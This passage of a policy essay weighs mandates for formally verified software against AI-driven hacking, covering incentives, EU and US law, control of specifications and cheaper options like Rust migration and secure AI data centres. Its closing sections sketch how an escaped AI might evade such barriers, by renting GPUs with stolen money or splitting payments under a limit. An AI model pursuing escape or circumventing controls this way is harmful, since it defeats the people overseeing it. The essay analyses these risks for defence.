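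The same arithmetic would justify almost any other $18 trillion programme that claimed to reduce the risk by half a percentage point. Even someone who accepts the high probability has to ask whether governments could reduce the risk more by spending the money differently, for example on securing the few thousand buildings that contain most of the world's AI chips. If the danger is only a few years away, ten years of normal turnover is too slow. The $3 trillion of extra waste from a two-year deadline would then be small compared with the harm, but factories still couldn't build the machines in time.

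## Who would have to agree, and who could enforce the rule?

A universal mandate might benefit the world more than it costs, but no single company would receive all of the benefit. Suppose two companies sell competing records systems to hospitals. Proving a system safe costs its maker $10 million, but saves the maker $3 million in emergency repairs and saves hospitals and patients $15 million in losses from break-ins. If only one company does it, its product ships six months late and it loses $4 million in profit to the other.

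The table gives each company's result in millions of dollars, compared with neither company proving anything.

| | B proves | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A proves | A −7, B −7 | A −11, B +4 |
| A waits | A +4, B −11 | A 0, B 0 |

A is $11 million better off waiting, whatever B does. B is in the same position, so neither proves its system. If both proved their systems, the companies would lose $14 million, but hospitals and patients would gain $30 million.

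If a law bound both companies, neither could win customers by shipping early, so both could raise their prices to recover the $7 million, and hospitals would still be better off. The law would have to cover imports, or a foreign company could undercut them both. A large buyer could get the same result without a law. If one agency bought for every hospital in the country, it could refuse unproved systems and pay $8 million more for each proved one. Each company would then gain $1 million by proving its system. The Paris metro's operator had this kind of power over its supplier.

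Cheaper proofs could also solve the problem. If AI cut the cost to $2 million and shortened the delay enough that A lost only $0.5 million in sales by going first, A would gain $0.5 million by proving its system alone. Microsoft may already be in this position with its cryptographic library, since no law made it start the proofs.

### Who could move everyone at once?

A few companies control parts of computing that nearly everyone else depends on. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that sells the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of those chips, and Nvidia designs most of the ones used for AI. Microsoft, Apple and Google supply the operating systems on most laptops and phones. Amazon, Microsoft and Google receive more than half of what the world spends on cloud infrastructure.

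| Who | What they could require | How people could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of chip equipment and advanced chips | a proof checker in every new AI chip | use chips already sold, or buy from a country outside the rule |
| Operating-system companies | a warning about unproved programs, and later a refusal to run them | install a different system |
| Cloud companies | a proof for each program on a rented server | build a private data centre |
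| App stores | a proof with each new app | use a website or another store |
| Government buyers | proofs for the products they buy | sell to other customers, or get a waiver |

None of these companies has much reason to act alone, because its customers could switch to a rival. Governments would have to make them act, and for AI chips fairly few governments would need to agree. The Netherlands, Taiwan, the United States, Japan and South Korea together control most of the supply of advanced chips and the machines that make them.

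Export controls give some idea of how well such a rule could be enforced. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, though it has changed the rules several times. The controls have made the chips harder to get, but smugglers have evaded them, and Chinese companies now have a strong reason to design their own. Unlike export controls, a checker inside each chip would still restrict what a smuggled chip could run, but it wouldn't affect chips from a factory that left the checker out.

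A mandate that covered ordinary computing would need the agreement of far more governments. Competition law might also hinder enforcement. Since 2024 the European Union has required Apple to allow other app stores on iPhones, which makes it harder to use Apple's store as the place to check proofs.

### Who is hard to reach?

Much open-source software has no vendor that a regulator could fine or a customer could pressure. Volunteers maintain many of the libraries inside commercial products, and AI tools could find flaws in a library faster than a few volunteers can repair them.

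If AI tools reported 5,000 flaws to volunteers who had time to fix only 200 (4%), the volunteers would have even less time for proofs, because reviewing a specification for a whole library is usually much harder than fixing one reported flaw.

Slow repairs are becoming more dangerous. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* relays a third-hand account, from the trade in secret software flaws, that when one group uses AI to find a new flaw, a dozen others find it within a day or two because they all use similar models.

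A law requiring volunteer maintainers to write proofs would mainly cause them to quit. Governments, charities or AI companies could write the proofs instead, but the maintainers would still have to accept the changes, and they have good reason to be careful. In 2024 a contributor who had spent about two years gaining the trust of the volunteer behind xz, a compression library, was found to have hidden a backdoor in it. Once maintainers had agreed on a specification, proofs could make it less risky to accept patches from strangers, because a checker could confirm that the patched library still met the specification.

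The rule would also be hard to enforce on makers of cheap devices, because a company that sells a $20 camera may have no security staff and may not exist in three years. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* also mentions industrial control systems and the software that small banks and hospitals use, whose suppliers have little incentive to improve them. Some owners would rather let a system be hacked continuously than shut it down to repair it.

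States with their own computing industries would be the hardest to bring under the rule. China has its own chip designers, operating systems and cloud companies, so it could reject a mandate without losing access to computing. If proofs slow down AI development, a government that stays outside the rule may also gain an advantage over those inside it, and governments will know this when they decide whether to sign.

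### What European law requires

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) is the broadest software-security law now in force. It covers nearly all hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a network. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any flaw in their products that attackers are exploiting. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that the first warning is due within 24 hours, even if someone else wrote the flawed component.

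The main security requirements apply from 11 December 2027. A company that breaks them may have to pay €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Products on the market before then are exempt unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them, though the reporting duties still apply. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* (2026) adds that those duties continue even after the manufacturer stops supporting the product.

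The Act doesn't require proofs. Its essential requirements, reproduced in cyberresilienceact.eu's *The CRA; Annexes I–VIII*, call for "effective and regular tests and reviews". Products must go on sale without *known* exploitable vulnerabilities, whereas the main advantage of a proof is ruling out unknown ones. Manufacturers may assess most products themselves. Operating systems, the software that runs virtual machines, and tamper-resistant processors face stricter procedures, but these rely on documents, inspections and tests. The EU may also require certificates for a short list of critical products, but only the highest grades of the certification scheme involve formal methods.

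As AI finds more flaws, more of them will count as "known". If a library has a known flaw that attackers could exploit in a new product, the manufacturer will have to fix it before selling the product. The Act doesn't apply to unpaid open-source contributors, and it exempts the foundations that support them from fines. It puts the duty on companies that build the code into products for sale, which gives them a reason to pay for repairs, and perhaps for proofs, that volunteers can't manage. The EU may also set up voluntary schemes in which others attest to the security of open-source code, and a machine-checked proof would fit well into one.

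Greenbone's *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026) cites a survey by two open-source organisations in which 66% of software producers were unfamiliar with the Cyber Resilience Act, a larger share than the year before. Greenbone sells security products and may gain from publicising the figure, but it did not run the survey.

The Act also limits what one European country can do alone. France could not require proofs for every phone sold there, because member states may not add their own cybersecurity conditions for putting a product on the market. But any buyer, public or private, may ask for more than the Act requires, and a member state may set stricter rules for the products that operators of essential services use. A single country could therefore start requiring proofs for critical infrastructure, but requiring them for all products would take new EU law.

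The second law is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024), which covers products put on the market after 8 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so people who are injured or lose property or personal data because of defective software can claim compensation without showing that anyone was careless. The manufacturer is still liable if a hacker exploits the defect, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

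Each EU country has to write the directive into its own law. Less than four months before the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Britain is considering a similar change, but its Law Commission doesn't expect to publish a final report until late 2027.

This directive doesn't require proofs either, and it moves only part of the loss onto the manufacturer, because companies can't claim under it. Suppose patients bear $5 million of the $15 million loss in the hospital example, and the software maker has to compensate them. Company A would still be $6 million better off waiting, down from $11 million.

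Two of its rules could push demand for proofs in opposite directions. A product is not defective just because a better one exists, so the existence of a proved program doesn't by itself make an unproved one defective. A manufacturer can also normally escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge of the time, but manufacturers will be able to use that defence less often as AI provers find more bugs.

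### What American policy dropped

In February 2024 the White House announced a technical report that urged software makers to use memory-safe languages (*ONCD Rallies Industry, Academia, and Civil Society to Join Effort*, 2024). The report also made the case for memory-safe hardware and formal methods, according to Black's *Reliability in Building Blocks for Secure Software*. Bernardi and colleagues quote its description of testing as "necessary but insufficient" for fully reducing vulnerabilities at scale. But these were recommendations that no company had to follow.

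The Biden administration's one requirement with some force was that companies selling software to federal agencies sign a form stating that they followed certain secure development practices. The administration also planned to write the form into federal procurement rules, and in its 2023 strategy it aimed to make software developers liable for insecure products.

The Trump administration has dropped all of this. It withdrew the procurement plan first, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026). In January 2026 the Office of Management and Budget's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026) made the compulsory form optional, calling it "unproven and burdensome". Each agency now decides what evidence to ask for, and may still use the form or request a list of a program's components. The memo mentions neither memory safety nor formal methods.

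Lipner (2026), in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, disagrees that the form was a heavy burden. Lipner, who cancelled Digital's VAX security kernel in 1990 and now runs the industry group SAFECode, says any company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet its requirements. SAFECode's main complaint was that the form covered too few practices.

The cyber strategy of March 2026 continues in the same direction. In it, the administration promises to avoid "costly checklist[s]", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Analyzing "President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America"* (2026). Mayer Brown (2026) describes the strategy as a departure from the earlier plan to shift liability to developers. The government's remaining interest in memory safety and proofs is mostly in research, such as DARPA's project to translate C into Rust.

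A federal agency could still require proofs in a contract, but nothing obliges it to. The same administration has set firm dates for agencies to adopt post-quantum cryptography, so it doesn't oppose every technical mandate, but that one addressed a specific threat and relied on finished standards.

### Who would write the specification?

A proof checker enforces any specification that somebody gives it, including a bad one:

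*For every message m that a program sends, the program also sends a copy of m to the interior ministry.*

A ban on a type of program is much easier to write down than a rule that a program "harms nobody". A chip that checked proofs could enforce the ban as strictly as memory safety, and the chip's owner couldn't switch the check off. Under a universal mandate, whoever controlled the specification could ban a type of program from every powerful computer in the world. Critics of the proposal are right to treat this power as a danger in itself, even if the first specification is harmless.

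Davidad's design for AI chips forbids secret rules and any help with spying, to prevent such abuse. But a government that could replace the rules might also replace those protections. The design allows new rules every 10 minutes, which is too fast for any parliament or outside expert to review them.

One safeguard would be to divide control of the rules. A chip might accept a new specification only if five of seven governments signed it. Any three could then block an abuse, but they could also block an urgent repair to the proof checker. A smaller group could have the power to issue emergency rules that expired after a few days, though no arrangement like this can be both very fast and very hard to abuse.

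Supporters of the mandate can reply that doing nothing may concentrate power too. If AI can break into any computer that lacks proofs, the first company or government with such an AI gains power over everyone else. This is a serious argument for proving that systems resist attack, but a much weaker one for giving anyone the power to decide what all programs may do.

Some people also fear that a mandate would end general-purpose computing, in which anyone can write a program and run it. Proofs are in one respect more open than existing controls such as app stores, because a proof checker accepts a valid proof from anybody, while an app store can reject a program because of who wrote it. But the specification could still be restrictive. For example, a rule that no program may run code it has downloaded would sound like a safety measure but would ban most web browsers. Large software companies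 would probably help write the rules, and could favour those that hurt their competitors.

Exempting less powerful machines would protect hobbyists and students. But officials would have to keep raising the threshold as ordinary laptops became faster, or a rule meant for data centres would eventually apply to home computers.

Small companies have a simpler problem: they have fewer customers to spread the cost of a proof across. A $1 million proof costs 10 cents per customer for a company with 10 million customers, but $1,000 per customer for a company with 1,000. AI reduces the cost, but the most impressive AI provers belong to companies such as Anthropic and Google. Under a mandate, small companies might therefore have to buy proofs from the companies whose AI made the mandate necessary.

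The Cyber Resilience Act makes a few allowances for small firms. For example, they can't be fined for missing the 24-hour reporting deadline. Exempting them from proofs would be riskier, because attackers can exploit a small company's program as easily as a large one's. Giving them free components that come with proofs would be better. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* suggests paying for libraries of reusable specifications and lending verification engineers to organisations that need them.

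### Would rival governments trust each other's proofs?

Governments have reasons to distrust foreign security standards. In 2013, leaked documents indicated that the NSA had planted a weakness in a method for generating random numbers that NIST had published as a standard. NIST later withdrew the method. A program could have been proven to follow that standard exactly and still have been vulnerable to the NSA.

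A government that knew of a soundness bug in the official proof checker and kept it secret could produce false proofs for its own programs while everyone else followed the rule.

If a developer publishes a program, its specification and its proof in a common format, each government can check them with software written by its own experts, without having to trust the developer, a testing laboratory or another country's inspectors. A machine could then accept a program only if, say, American, Chinese and Indian checkers all accepted the proof. If an attacker had a one in ten chance of getting a false proof past each checker, and those chances were independent, the chance of getting one past all three would be one in a thousand. The chances may not be independent, since the false proof of July 2026 got past both the official Lean checker and a slightly outdated version of another one.

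Governments could reduce the risk further by using proof checkers that have themselves been proved correct, such as Candle. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* recommends paying rewards for soundness bugs and recording them publicly like any other vulnerability. A government that relied on a secret bug would then risk somebody else finding it and collecting the reward.

Open proofs would also help ordinary buyers, such as hospitals. Hospitals usually can't tell a secure product from an insecure one, so they are unwilling to pay more for security. An open proof is much better evidence of security than a sales brochure, but the hospital would still need someone to read the specification and explain what it leaves out.

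Secret software is harder to check, since no government will publish the software in its missiles. An auditing program like the one in *Attestable Audit* could check that software without revealing it, but both sides would have to trust the hardware running the auditor, which one of them would probably have made.

A proof also cannot show which program a machine is running, or how many machines a country has. A government could publish valid proofs for every data centre it had declared and train an unproved AI in an undeclared one. To find it, other governments would need chip sales records, satellite images, data on electricity use, and spies.

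## Would a smaller requirement give most of the benefit?

A universal mandate needs new chips and an agreement between rival governments, but engineers can already formally verify small components, rewrite old code or isolate it in compartments, and tighten security in AI data centres. A single country or donor could pay for any of these measures.

### Proving the programs that everyone shares

*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends starting with widely used open-source programs of fewer than 200,000 lines, and names five candidates. Its estimate of the work starts from seL4, which took 20 person-years for about 10,000 lines, and assumes that effort grows with the square of a program's length. If AI makes the work ten times faster, the formula is:

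    person-years = 20 × (lines ÷ 10,000)² ÷ 10

The table applies this to the five programs. The last column assumes instead that engineers could divide each program into independent pieces the size of seL4, so effort would grow in proportion to the program's size.

| Program | What it does | Lines | Person-years, square rule | Person-years, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firecracker | runs virtual machines in Amazon's cloud | 50,000 | 50 | 10 |
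| zlib | compresses data | 55,000 | 61 | 11 |
| libcurl | transfers files over the internet | 149,000 | 444 | 30 |
| KVM | runs virtual machines on Linux | 150,000 | 450 | 30 |
| SQLite | stores data in phones, browsers and apps | 156,000 | 487 | 31 |

At seL4's cost of about $150,000 per person-year, all five would cost between $17 million and $224 million. That range may be too narrow, because the formula is based on one kernel and on line counts that vary with what people include. The database study in the section on chips counted 404,000 lines in SQLite, and using that count would raise the square rule's estimate for SQLite to about 3,300 person-years.

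The amount of work also depends on what the proof has to show. The seL4 figure is for full functional correctness, but Anthropic needed only weeks for its no-crash proofs. For simple properties, the essay's forecast that AI would speed up verification by 3 to 10 times over the next few years therefore now looks too cautious. Nobody has yet shown that a database can be proved fully correct as quickly.

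People also have to use the proved version. Researchers spent ten years developing miTLS, a verified program for encrypting internet connections, but few people adopted it. Its functions differ from those of the popular OpenSSL, so developers would have had to rewrite their applications to switch. A funder could avoid this problem by proving the code people already run correct, if its maintainers agree.

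The proofs then have to keep working as the program is updated. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London, reports that Amazon's engineers found that small, apparently unrelated edits made proofs in Dafny fail. For one product, the problem became bad enough to delay releases.

### Moving C to Rust

DARPA's TRACTOR programme, short for Translating All C to Rust, aims to automate the rewriting of old C code. A literal translation achieves little, because code that handles raw memory addresses in C becomes Rust code marked "unsafe", which the compiler can't fully check. Consider a function that adds up a list of numbers:

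    C:     total(address of the first item, number of items)
    Rust:  total(list)

Nothing in the C version connects the two inputs, so a programmer with a three-item list can pass the number 4 by mistake, and the function will read past the end. The Rust version takes a list that carries its own length. To convert the C version to Rust, the translator has to work out that the second input is the list's length, not a number of bytes or a limit on the total, and then change every part of the program that calls the function. TRACTOR aims to produce Rust that a skilled programmer might have written.

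IFP's Great Refactor plan aims to move open-source code to Rust for $1 a line, while proving the five programs above would cost $30 to $400 a line. Nobody has yet met the $1 target at this scale, and the move would ensure memory safety but not correctness. Even so, if memory errors cause about 70% of serious vulnerabilities, moving to Rust would remove far more of them per dollar than full proofs would.

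Much old software is written in other languages. Banks and governments still depend on COBOL, and each supplier added its own extensions. Researchers who tried to define COBOL formally in the 1990s said their work applied to only "40% of COBOL", according to *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* Translating a COBOL program into a modern language would make proof tools available, but proving the translation faithful would require a formal definition of COBOL, which is missing.

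### Isolating old systems

Compartments work even if nobody understands the old code, as they did on Boeing's helicopter. The US military has many systems that run such code. DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* warns that the hacking group Volt Typhoon is already exploiting weaknesses in ageing infrastructure, and recommends formal methods as a remedy.

Congress has taken a small step in that direction. Shull (2026) quotes a Senate Armed Services Committee report that directs the Secretary of Defense to develop a strategy for using formal methods. This is much weaker than the A1 requirement of the 1980s, because it doesn't require suppliers to prove anything.

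A commenter on *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* suggests a more ambitious version of isolation, which is to make a small set of changes to Linux and prove that no program in a sandbox can then write to a file outside it. The proof would have to show that no bug elsewhere in the kernel breaks the sandbox. It would also need a complete machine-readable model of the hardware, and the commenter says nobody has released one for any hardware in production use.

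### AI data centres first

AI companies could improve their security quickly without proofs. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls, adapted from a NIST catalogue, to stop organised criminals and dishonest employees from stealing a model's weights. RAND designed the controls so that a company could put them in place within 6 to 12 months.

Stopping the most capable governments takes more. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes special buildings for running trained models. Engineers would divide the computers into zones, connect some of them with one-way data diodes, and formally verify the protocols that carry messages between zones. RAND says developers could build these centres today with proven technology.

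A simple limit on outgoing data shows why such a building suits formal methods. Suppose a model's weights take up 400 gigabytes, and a device is proved to let no more than 10 kilobytes leave the building each second. A thief who used the whole connection would need 463 days to send out the weights. But 10 kilobytes is about 2,500 tokens, enough to send replies to perhaps 50 people at once, so the limit would not work for a public chatbot with millions of users.

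RAND's design has similar drawbacks. It requires fixed software, few outside connections and tight control over who enters the building, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency services and pilot projects. Fixed software makes proofs much easier to maintain, but a company that changes its systems every week could no longer do so.

### What funders are paying for

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 with £59 million. ARIA now aims to use AI to make mathematical modelling and formal verification much faster and more widely applicable, so that engineers can use them for secure software, hardware and physical infrastructure.

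ARIA also funds Keystone, a project by Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL to build formally verified software for serving large language models. Donaldson, one of its leaders, moved from proofs to random testing about ten years ago because proofs didn't scale to real programs. The AI models of late 2025 changed Donaldson's mind. Donaldson used one of them to complete a sizeable proof in Lean, with no previous experience of the language.

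Serving a model is harder to specify than it may seem. Computers round most fractions, so the order of an addition can change the answer:

    (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3  =  0.6000000000000001
    0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)  =  0.6

A GPU splits a sum among thousands of threads, which may add the numbers in different orders. Because the computer rounds as it adds, the order can change the result. A specification must therefore either fix the order, which may slow the program down, or limit how far the result may be from the exact answer. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular testing tool for Python, warns that proofs about AI models are irrelevant if they treat these rounded numbers as exact.

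The HighVoltage project has the narrower goal of verifying about 1,200 lines of Linux networking code. The code implements the WireGuard handshake, in which two computers agree on keys for an encrypted connection. Companies use WireGuard for private networks and industrial control systems. Galois is attempting the proof with established tools in Rocq, while Math, Inc. is attempting it in Lean. They will deliver either a machine-checked proof that the code is memory-safe and follows the protocol, or a detailed account of where the tools and AI models fell short. RAND's Center on AI, Security, and Technology conceived and funded the project. Galois doesn't give its cost.

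*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. It predicts that proofs will secure substantial portions of vulnerable components but will not eliminate every risk.

### Regenerating the code

Adam Chlipala would rather replace old code than protect it. In a comment on *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse*, Chlipala suggests that organisations keep their specifications and regularly regenerate all their code according to the latest best practices. Chlipala worries that people in a hurry will spend too much effort "hardening rickety conventional code bases", and argues that if AI becomes good enough to break every company's software, we should also be ready to use it to write better software.

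The best evidence that this could work is the small system, from application to chip, that Hickey built in five weeks with consumer AI subscriptions. Hickey argues that machine-checked proofs save time in such projects because AI agents write code faster than anyone can review it. But Hickey is a specialist in formal methods and doesn't claim that others would get the same results. The system was also new, so nobody already depended on it.

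People often depend on behaviour that no specification mentions. Suppose a hospital program has to list every patient on a ward, and the old version happens to list them alphabetically. A regenerated version lists them by time of arrival, which also meets the specification. If another program relies on alphabetical order, it may attach a test result to the wrong patient. The hospital has to look for problems like this before it can safely switch to the regenerated version, while an attacker can use a new AI model on the day it comes out.

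The table compares the five routes.

| Route | What it prevents | How soon | Cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proving five shared programs | violations of their specifications | weeks for "does not crash", probably years for full correctness | roughly $17 million to $224 million | flaws in all other software |
| Moving 100 million lines to Rust | most memory errors in that code | by 2030, if the tools work | $100 million (IFP's target) | logic errors and stolen passwords |
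| Isolating old software | the spread of a break-in | a few years for a complex system | $18 million for a helicopter and a small drone | everything inside the broken compartment |
| Securing AI data centres | theft of models and tampering | 6 to 12 months for RAND's 262 controls, longer for new buildings | unknown | misuse by authorised people |
| Regenerating code | whatever the specification rules out | weeks for a small new system, unknown for a large old one | one specialist and AI subscriptions, for a small system | needs that nobody wrote down |

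### An attacker needs only one way in

Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that finding and fixing bugs can't keep computers safe, because an attacker needs only one bug that the defender missed. In one month of 2026, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox with help from AI models, more than in the previous 15 months combined. Galois sells verification services, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, but simple arithmetic supports it.

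Suppose a program has 500 exploitable bugs and its developers fix 95% of them, leaving 25. If an attacker has a 10% chance of finding each one, the chance of finding at least one is 93%. If the developers fix 99%, five bugs remain and the attacker's chance is still 41%.

The same argument counts against proving only some components, because attackers can target the unproven ones. HighVoltage might prove that the WireGuard handshake is secure, but the handshake runs inside the Linux kernel, and an attacker who finds a bug elsewhere in the kernel can read the keys from memory.

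Isolation helps the defender because it can force an attacker to break through several barriers in turn. If the attacker has a 41% chance of breaking each of three barriers, the chance of breaking all three is about 7%. That assumes the chances are independent, which they won't be if one AI model is good at finding bugs in all three. But if one barrier has a sound proof of safety, an attack that has to pass through it fails, however many bugs the other two have.

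A smaller mandate should therefore choose components by where they sit in a system as well as by how widely they are used. A bug in zlib or SQLite may let an attacker into one program, but proving both would still leave many other ways in. Firecracker and KVM separate cloud customers from each other, so an attacker who controls one customer's virtual machine usually has to get through them to reach another's. Proving them would protect customers from each other's unproved software, provided the kernel and hardware underneath are also sound. The firmware that checks the first program a computer runs and the data diode between two networks are also worth proving early.

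Barriers don't protect the contents of a database from an attacker who has taken over the database program. Administrators also leave passwords in unprotected files or give programs more access than they need, and an attacker can use these mistakes to get past a barrier that works exactly as specified.

Most places will therefore need to keep fixing bugs for years. RAND's *Hardening Critical Infrastructure Software in an Era of Rapid AI Advancement* (2026) proposes expert meetings, in cycles of four to six weeks, to give operators of critical infrastructure practical guidance on using AI to examine their software. This would be cheap, and operators could start before any proof is ready.

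### How far would secure computers reduce the danger from AI?

Omohundro argues that safe infrastructure would limit what any AI could do, whatever its goals. Engineers would design each system so that a specified class of adversaries provably could not break it, for example by making it leak its cryptographic keys. An AI that wanted to take over a power station through its computers would face the same barrier as a human hacker, and greater intelligence would not help it if the proof was correct. A great advantage of this approach is that nobody has to understand the AI.

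Hatfield-Dodds wants more verified software, but does not regard it as a substitute for work on making AI itself safe. *Formal Verification is Overrated* gives two reasons why verified software could not replace generally capable AI. One is that explicit programs probably won't outperform machine learning at the things machine learning does best, so people will keep using neural networks for those tasks, and somebody will have to deal with the risks.

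The other is that an AI that only gives advice can easily become one that acts:

    repeat:
        ask the AI which action would be best
        carry out that action

Even if every program involved were proven memory-safe, the system would still be an AI agent pursuing a goal in the world.

Omohundro's barriers would still apply to this agent, since it could act only through the permissions its owner gave it, but it would need some permissions to be useful. Suppose a company lets an agent pay invoices of up to $10,000, and a proved program enforces the limit. The agent could still send a fraudster $4.95 million in 500 payments of $9,900. A daily limit would stop that, if somebody thought of it beforehand and the company could accept delays to genuine payments.

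Secure computers would therefore reduce the danger most where an AI has to break into a computer system to do harm, such as by taking over a power grid or stealing another model's weights. They would help much less against an AI that persuades people to act for it, or one whose owner wants it to cause harm. Biological weapons are in between. A formally verified DNA synthesiser could refuse to make listed pathogens, but Hatfield-Dodds estimates that proving a sequence safe for people would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

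An AI that escapes from its developer's control can choose which computers to attack, so securing nine-tenths of them won't stop it if the rest are enough for it to run on. But a large model can't run well on just any computer, which favours protecting AI data centres first. A model with 400 gigabytes of weights needs at least five 80-gigabyte data-centre GPUs just to hold them, so securing the buildings that contain such chips could restrict it even while billions of laptops remained vulnerable.

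That protection has two gaps. First, an escaped AI with stolen money could rent GPUs like any other customer while the cloud company's software worked exactly as specified. Second, *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* observes that models with freely downloadable weights quickly follow the best closed ones. Once a downloadable model can do the same harm, an attacker no longer has to steal anything from a secure data centre.
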